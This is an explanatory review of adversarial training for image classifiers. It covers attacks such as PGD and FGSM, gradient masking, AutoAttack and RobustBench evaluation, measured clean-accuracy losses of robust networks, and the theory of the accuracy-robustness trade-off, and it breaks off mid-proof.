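# Adversarial training of image classifiers: robustness, accuracy and blind spots

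## What is adversarial training, and how are accuracy and robustness measured?

Adversarial training means training machine-learning models on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the models fail. In image classification, the alterations are usually too small for a person to notice. An attack algorithm changes each training image in the way that most damages the network's output, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. This produces a robust network. A standard network learns only from unaltered images, and an attacker who can change every pixel by a few percent can make it misclassify most photographs.

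Robust networks are usually less accurate than standard ones on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched 184 robust networks with standard networks of the same or a similar design and found average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks. Robust networks can also keep a confident output while someone gradually turns the image into a picture of something else. Researchers still dispute whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and why networks that resist small changes also fail to respond to large ones.

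### The classifier and its loss

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. Its prediction is the class with the largest logit. Most research in this area uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including deer, ships and frogs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the output is a list of ten logits.

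The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. In this example, the loss is 0.07 if the first class is the true one and 3.07 if the second is.

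Standard training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss on the training images. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of images with respect to the weights (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images, not seen in training, that the network classifies correctly.

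### Adversarial examples

The same calculation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use this gradient to change the image so that the loss increases. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradients this way to test how easily an adversary could evade several common kinds of classifier. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the weakness in deep image networks at about the same time. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), they coined the term "adversarial example" for an image that looks almost identical to a correctly classified one but receives the wrong class. They also proposed training on such images, but their method had to solve a slow optimisation problem for every image, which made the idea almost unusable on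 large data sets.

To make "almost identical" precise, researchers fix a threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make. It usually consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, which caps that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

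These two budgets allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the most the ℓ∞ budget allows, produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can instead shift one colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the norm and budget are given with it.

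A 3% change to each pixel can change a classifier's decision because many small effects add up. Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes at a score of zero, and the score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but together they raise it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An image that scored −0.9 now scores about 0.06 and crosses to the other class. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.017.

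In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas others had earlier suggested that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. If a linear function has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by up to εmn. The largest possible shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

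Later measurements count against the strict version of this account. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at edges, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version did not lie on the same piece. The network also bent considerably more along the attack direction than along a random one. Small changes to the pixels can still add up across several pieces, though, wherever the slope at the original image remains a reasonable approximation over the distance that the budget allows.

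### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Standard training minimises the average of L(θ, x, y), the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x of class y. They replaced the loss at the image with the worst loss anywhere in the allowed set S around it:

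minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of: max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the change to the image. For an ℓ∞ threat model, S contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Their advantage is that they define success without reference to any particular attack. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change to that image can produce a large loss.

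Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss is a function of thousands of pixel values and has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues examined these peaks by running a gradient search called projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but very similar in height, and no run found one with a much higher loss. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

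One step of adversarial training with PGD runs as follows.

1. The algorithm adds to every pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε, so that the search starts at a random point inside the budget.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at that point.
3. It moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient and ignoring its size.
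4. It projects the result back into the allowed set. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means resetting any value that has moved further than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value.
5. It repeats the gradient, the signed step and the projection a set number of times.
6. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked image, and updates the weights to lower that loss.

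For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 100 may then range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 95 and the gradient stays positive, the first six steps take it to 97, 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The seventh would take it to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108. In a real attack the gradient can change sign between steps, because changing thousands of other pixel values alters the effect of this one. Each weight update needs seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, while standard training needs only the one for the weights.

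The last step updates the weights without accounting for the fact that changing them also changes which perturbation is the worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the whole min-max objective. Neural networks of this kind are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily throughout training.

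They also found that the network has to be large enough. After PGD training, some small networks put every image in the same class, even though they could learn the task from ordinary images.

### The single-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes one gradient at the original image and moves every pixel by the whole budget at once:

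attacked image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation, as in the example with 3,072 weights. For a network, it is a guess based on the slope at one point, but it can still cause many errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

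FGSM also required little enough computation to make adversarial training practical for the first time. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked images, recomputing the attack as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM images fell to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size instead still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images.

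A network that resists an attack made in one large step may still misclassify images altered in several small steps. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images at larger budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces. They showed no robustness against PGD and also did poorly on unaltered images. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for the two attacks to find similar perturbations, and FGSM training worked reasonably well.

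### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Robust accuracy is ideally the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Computing that share is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and report the share of images the network still classifies correctly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces this convention to Mądry and colleagues.

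Their CIFAR-10 network shows how much measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design under standard training. With ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust, because a better attack may still succeed, so every attack result is an upper bound on the ideal robust accuracy.

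The bound can be very loose. The most common cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not lead towards the adversarial examples that exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, whose developers claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values. Some made random choices at test time, which made any single gradient unreliable. Others ran long chains of computation through which gradients vanished or exploded.

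Athalye and colleagues built an attack for each case. When a defence preprocessed the image in a way that had no derivative, they ran the preprocessing normally in the forward pass but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. When a defence used randomness, they averaged over many random draws. They completely broke six of the seven defences that masked gradients and partially broke the other. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, and the attacks did not disprove its claims.

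Large logits alone can also cause masking. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes none of its predictions, but it pushes the probability of the top class towards 1 and the others towards 0. If the true class leads by 110, every other class has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is smaller than any nonzero number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network of this kind. A PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while a more varied set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The network's developers had reported 43.17%, close to the lower figure, but anyone who ran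 only the usual PGD attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients beats one that has it.
- An attack with no budget limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
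- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of the five can occur if the gradient attack is working properly. An attack with an unlimited budget, for instance, should always succeed, because it could replace the whole image. But a defence can show none of the five and still rely mainly on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built one that did in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Masking has also persisted despite the publicity it received. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) showed that two existing tests would have exposed it in a recent defence before the developers published their results.

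### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers would no longer have to tune an attack for every new defence. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all of them.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε, check at preset iterations whether the loss is still rising, and halve the step when progress stalls, restarting from the best image so far. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that Croce and Hein built from a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by the same constant leaves that ratio unchanged, so scaling up the logits cannot make the gradient vanish. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack,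 tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, so it works even where gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from published defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. It was comparatively small for a publicly available network from Mądry and colleagues, which had a robust accuracy of 44.04% against a reported 47.04%. These results fit Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks fairly well for networks trained against PGD, but they show that the conjecture was a very poor reason to trust PGD tests of other defences.

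RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed the data sets, norms and budgets in advance, so that results from different papers refer to the same test. Four of its tracks supplied the networks that Bunzel compared in 2026:

| Images | Norm | Budget ε | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
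| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same format, 100 classes) | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 |

The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence that standard attacks cannot test fairly: networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that use randomness, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. For the rest, it lists clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and, where someone has found a stronger attack, the lower accuracy under that attack.

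The last column is there because AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Square Attack had lowered accuracy on this network much further than the gradient attacks, which is one of the five warning signs. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

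*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the de facto standard but reports evidence that tests at one fixed budget are brittle. A leaderboard rank reflects robust accuracy at only one budget, and two networks that are equal at 8/255 can differ widely at 4/255 or 12/255. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) examines how comparisons between networks shift as the budget grows.

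### Attack results and certificates

A certificate is a proof, for a particular network and image, that no change within the budget alters the predicted class. The share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified is a lower bound on the ideal robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

The gap between the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from certification is occasionally narrow. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that its developers had trained to be easy to certify, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The network correctly classified 93.96% of the test images under AutoAttack, and was certified robust on 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so its robustness is unknown for 64 of the 10,000 test images.

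For most networks the lower bound is far less informative, because certification methods often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially for networks not trained for certification. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. RobustBench therefore lists only attack results. A robust accuracy of 60% there means that the best attack so far has failed on 60% of the images, and a stronger attack may lower that figure.

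### The Jacobian, singular values and level sets

Robust accuracy records whether the predicted class survives. To describe how a network's output responds to a change, researchers use its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels at a given image. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, start from the approximation

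f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J δ

where f gives the logits, J is the Jacobian at x, and δ is a small change to the image. Imagine a network with two pixels and two classes, A and B, and this Jacobian:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 2 | −1 |
| Logit B | −1 | 2 |

Brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 raises logit A by 0.2 and lowers logit B by 0.1. The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. Brightening pixel 1 and darkening pixel 2 by equal amounts changes the logits by three times the length of the pixel change. Brightening both pixels equally changes the logits by the same length as the pixel change. These two factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values of the matrix, and the two directions are its principal input directions. The largest singular value, 3, is the spectral norm, so a small change to the pixels can move the logits by at most three times its ℓ2 length. The condition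 number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is also 3 here.

Brightening one pixel and darkening the other moves the logits apart, so it changes the prediction quickly. Brightening both pixels raises the two logits by the same amount, and because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, the network's confidence in each class doesn't change.

All the inputs that give the same confidence for a class form a level set, much as all the points at one height form a contour line on a map. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the gradient of the confidence is perpendicular to the level set. Confidence is constant along any path inside the level set, so its rate of change is zero. That rate is the dot product of the gradient and the direction of travel, and if neither is zero,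 their dot product is zero only when they are perpendicular. In the two-pixel network, the gradient points towards brightening one pixel and darkening the other, and the level set runs along the direction that brightens both.

Real images can change in far more ways without changing the output. The Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 classifier's logits has ten rows and 3,072 columns, so it has at most ten nonzero singular values. At least 3,062 independent directions in pixel space therefore have no effect on any logit, to first order. The level set for the confidence in a single class usually has 3,071 dimensions, one fewer than the space of images.

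An adversarial attack changes an image mostly along the gradient and exploits over-sensitivity, in which the predicted class changes although the true class does not. Changing the image at right angles to the gradient, and adjusting the direction to follow the curved level set, may produce an image that people would put in another class while the network's confidence in the original class stays high. This failure is called under-sensitivity, and a region of images where it occurs is called a blind spot.

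## How much accuracy do robust image classifiers lose?

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but not what the same design achieves after standard training. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% is a loss of 2 points or 10. Bunzel set out to measure this loss for all 186 networks from 2018 to 2024 on RobustBench's four tracks, by comparing each network's clean accuracy with several standard baselines.

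Three of these baselines come from Papers with Code, a public collection of leaderboards. They are the best standard result on each data set, the median result, and the best result up to the year the robust network appeared. For the matched baseline, Bunzel looked up the published accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture. When no such figure existed, Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy. This gave 90 exact matches and 94 proxies, and left two networks unmatched.

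The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Track | Best standard network | Best up to the same year | Median standard network | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 29.5 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 17.9 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

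### Why the baseline matters

On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, the robust networks have a mean clean accuracy of 87.5%. That is 12.0 points below the best standard network, which reaches 99.5%, and 7.6 points below standard networks of matched architecture. The 4.4-point difference between these gaps reflects the choice of baseline, since the best standard networks use stronger architectures and some were also trained on hundreds of millions of additional images. A user who chooses a typical robust network over the best classifier available gives up 12.0 points, but 7.6 points is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

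The leaderboard baselines also have problems. The ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0% because they include networks that learned from only one or a few examples per class, so their median is a weak baseline. The CIFAR leaderboards have only 20 to 22 entries, and their current hosts have trimmed them. Bunzel's best standard result on CIFAR-10 up to 2018 is 93.57%, but Mądry and colleagues had already reported 95.2% for their standard network, and one of Bunzel's matched baselines, from a 2016 paper, is 96.0%.

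The set of robust networks also includes outliers. The largest loss on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, 54.8 points, belongs to a five-layer network trained to be easy to certify. RobustBench lists its clean accuracy as 44.73%. Four other networks on the track are failed defences with a robust accuracy below 2%, and they are more accurate on clean images than the average entry. Removing all five lowers the mean loss against the best standard network only from 12.0 to 11.7 points, so they don't explain the result.

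### The ten most robust networks on each track

Bunzel also examined the ten networks with the highest robust accuracy on each track, because an average over seven years of research includes many networks that nobody would choose today. The losses below are relative to leaderboard entries that the site lists as using no extra training data.

| Track | Mean clean accuracy of the top ten | Loss against the best | Loss against the median |
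|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 93.65% | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 93.80% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 74.87% | 21.2 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 77.94% | 13.1 | 4.6 |

On CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, the most robust networks lose about half as much clean accuracy as the average entry, so greater robustness doesn't go with a larger loss in this track.

The leading CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ network in Bunzel's data has a clean accuracy of 93.60% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It uses MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. The robust figure is too high, since RobustBench lists 73.10% under an attack adapted to the operator. That is lower than the robust accuracy of the network it modifies, a very large one by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse networks also led the other three tracks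 in Bunzel's data, but RobustBench now lists lower robust accuracies for them, and they no longer lead. The correction hardly changes the accuracy loss, because the old and new leaders have very similar clean accuracies.

### Problems with the matched comparison

About half of the matches are proxies, and one proxy affects many of the strongest robust networks. These are WideResNet-70-16s, residual networks with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for this architecture and instead used the figure for the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

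The same 95.34% appears to have entered the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake. Bunzel reports that a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. The largest matched loss on the track, 34.48 points, also fits that baseline, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 at 60.86%. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Comparing the track's six single WideResNet-70-16s with 80.75% instead would reduce the mean matched loss from 17.5 to about 15.2 points. Also correcting the three entries that combine a WideResNet-70-16 with a standard network would reduce it to about 14.0. The mean for the ten exact matches is also 14.0, so that is the safer figure.

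Proxies also explain some of the rare cases in which a robust network seems to lose no accuracy. Bunzel counts two networks that beat their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on the ℓ2 track and one by 0.39 on ImageNet. But RobustBench lists three WideResNet-70-16s on the ℓ2 track above the 95.34% proxy, at 95.74%, 95.54% and 95.51%. None of them reaches the 96.0% of a standard WideResNet-28-10, which has less than a seventh as many parameters. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, no network beats its baseline. The closest, which combines the outputs of a robust network and a standard one, falls 0.11 points short.

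Even when the architectures match exactly, the measured loss depends on how well the standard network was trained. RobustBench's own standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 94.78% on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points below the published figure that Bunzel used. A robust network of the same architecture on the ℓ2 track has a clean accuracy of 95.16%, which is 0.8 points below the published figure but 0.4 points above RobustBench's. For ImageNet, Bunzel took standard accuracies from a library's original training recipes, although improved ones exist. Some of the "exact" ImageNet matches also ignore changes to the first layers of the robust network. Better standard training would increase the ImageNet loss and could remove the one case in which the robust network is more accurate.

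The training data also differ. Several leading robust networks were trained on 50 million to 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data, while the matched standard networks used none. If synthetic images would also improve standard training, the matched comparison understates how much accuracy these robust networks lose through adversarial training.

One of Bunzel's figure captions also gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, but readers can ignore that number because the paper's tables and RobustBench's entries both contradict it.

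### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Stronger networks have appeared since Bunzel's newest entries. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on real images and 50 million synthetic ones. Their largest network, ViT-L/2, has higher robust accuracy than every network on RobustBench's two CIFAR-10 tracks and its CIFAR-100 track. On ImageNet, RobustBench's top entry is still the strongest published result compared here.

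| Track | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | ViT-L/2 | 97.00% | 86.06% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | RobustBench |

The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ network is 3.7 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best standard network and only 0.2 points less accurate than a standard WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 is 13.6 points below the best standard network but 1.7 points above a standard WideResNet-28-10. Neither comparison shows that adversarial training no longer lowers accuracy. ViT-L/2 has 302 million parameters, compared with 36 million for the WideResNet, and was trained on far more images. Wu and colleagues compare ViT-L/2 only with other robust networks. A fair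 test would compare it with a second ViT-L/2 trained on the same images with the standard loss.

More recently, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used the internal features of an image generator as an additional training signal for a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/2. This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The paper's best ImageNet result, 76.30% clean and 56.42% robust, is below the leader's, but it came from a smaller network.

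Results at this level require a great deal of computation. Wu and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network for 10,000 epochs on specialised hardware. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, used a single consumer graphics card. Their baseline was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. After ordinary adversarial training, it reached 85.04% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 43.60% under twenty steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues had reported 87.3% and 45.8% nine years earlier.

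### What has changed since 2018

Mądry and colleagues' network scored 7.9 points lower on clean accuracy than the same design with standard training, close to the mean gap for such matched pairs across the whole track. RobustBench lists the network at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. ViT-L/2 scores 8.6 points higher on clean accuracy and 30.9 points higher on robust accuracy, so the additional robustness did not come from giving up clean accuracy.

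The yearly averages are less regular. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, Bunzel found that mean clean accuracy fell from 87.1% in 2018, when there was only one network, to 84.6% in 2020, then rose to 93.2% in 2023 and fell to 91.4% in 2024. These averages partly reflect which networks researchers chose to submit. On ImageNet, the mean rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, but the 2019 entry is a ResNet-50, whose standard version reaches 76.5%, while many later entries use larger and newer architectures.

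Huang and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-34-10, the architecture that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues, without synthetic training images. It reached 89.18% clean accuracy and 57.71% robust accuracy, which are 2.0 and 13.7 points higher than the 2018 entry. Better training therefore improved robustness considerably without more images or a larger classifier, although the additional signal came from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain in clean accuracy came only with larger networks and more data.

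### Why the loss is larger for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2

The mean matched loss on CIFAR-10 is 3.5 points for ℓ2 and 7.6 for ℓ∞, but the two tracks contain different networks, so results for the same architecture give a cleaner comparison. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for both threat models with 50 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs, and its clean accuracy was 96.53% for ℓ2 and 94.35% for ℓ∞. A WideResNet-70-16 that Zekai Wang and colleagues trained in 2023 with the same amount of data reached 95.54% and 93.25%. The threat model alone therefore changes clean accuracy by a little over 2 points in these networks.

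An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is easier to train against than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but it is not a weaker threat against every network. Bunzel's explanation that the ℓ2 threat is weaker is therefore too simple. Huang and colleagues report results for both attacks on the WideResNet-70-16 trained for ℓ∞, and its robust accuracy was slightly lower under the ℓ2 attack (69.78%) than under the ℓ∞ attack (70.69%). Training the same architecture for ℓ2 raises robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack to about 85%, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy than training for ℓ∞.

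The difference may arise because the ℓ∞ budget allows some changes more than three times as long as any the ℓ2 budget allows, though these experiments do not test this explanation. A network trained for ℓ∞ has to keep its answer constant over much longer distances in those directions, so it may have to ignore more of the detail that separates classes.

Measurements at different budgets fit this account. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet-28-10 had a clean accuracy of 89.0% after training with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 85.7% with 4/255 and 58.4% with 16/255. The training used a single-step attack, so the size of the drop may not carry over to PGD training. Ordinary FGSM training at 16/255 left clean accuracy higher, at 74.6%, but robust accuracy was zero.

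### Why the loss is larger on CIFAR-100

In the exact matches, robust classifiers lose a mean of 7.9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 under the same ℓ∞ budget. The loss is also larger on CIFAR-100 when both datasets use the same architecture and nearly the same training. Zekai Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 reached 92.44% on CIFAR-10 and 72.58% on CIFAR-100, respectively 3.6 and 8.2 points below the published accuracies for standard training.

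On CIFAR-10, the error rate nearly doubles, from 4.0% to 7.6%. On CIFAR-100, it rises by about 40%, from 19.3% to 27.4%. The CIFAR-100 network loses more percentage points of accuracy, but its errors grow by a smaller proportion because standard networks already make many more mistakes on that data set.

Explanations for why the loss in points grows are still conjecture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Its classes are also more alike, so each image may be closer to the boundary with another class. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a mean matched loss of only 8.5 points. However, ImageNet's budget is half as large, and it has more training images per class than CIFAR-100.

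Some evidence supports a shortage of data as an explanation. Training on 50 million synthetic images instead of 1 million, from the same kind of generator, raised the clean accuracy of a robust WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 from 68.3% to 72.6%. On CIFAR-10, training on 20 million instead of 1 million raised it only from 91.1% to 92.4%. However, the networks with more images also trained for longer, and the comparison includes no standard networks trained on the same images. More data may help any classifier more on CIFAR-100, whether or not its training is adversarial.

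## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Nearly every robust network in these comparisons is less accurate on clean images than its standard counterpart, but results for existing networks can't show whether better training would close the gap. Theorists instead assume a known distribution of inputs and classes and ask whether any classifier could be both accurate and robust.

The Bayes classifier gives every input its most probable class, so no classifier has a lower error rate on unaltered inputs. It errs only on inputs that could belong to more than one class. If it also withstands the attack, accuracy and robustness don't conflict. If it doesn't, a robust classifier has to answer differently on some inputs, which usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

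### A distribution with a proven conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a distribution in which the Bayes classifier fails badly under attack. It has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input consists of one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the class with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

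Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 100 weak features with η = 0.3. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class 62% of the time. For class +1, the average of all 100 still has a mean of 0.3, but its standard deviation is 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so a classifier that uses its sign is right on 99.87% of unaltered inputs.

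An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, twice η, can subtract 0.6 from every weak feature of a class +1 input, which moves their means from 0.3 to −0.3. The weak features then have the same distribution as in class −1, and the accuracy of a classifier that averages them falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

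Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) for any perturbation budget of 2η or more.

1. Let α be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and β its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is wrong. The overall clean error is pα + (1 − p)β, which is at most δ.
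2. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the other class. A class +1 input with a correct strong feature now has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1.
3. Unaltered inputs from class −1 with a wrong strong feature have exactly the same distribution. No classifier can tell the two groups apart, and the answer +1 is right for the attacked group and wrong for the unaltered one.
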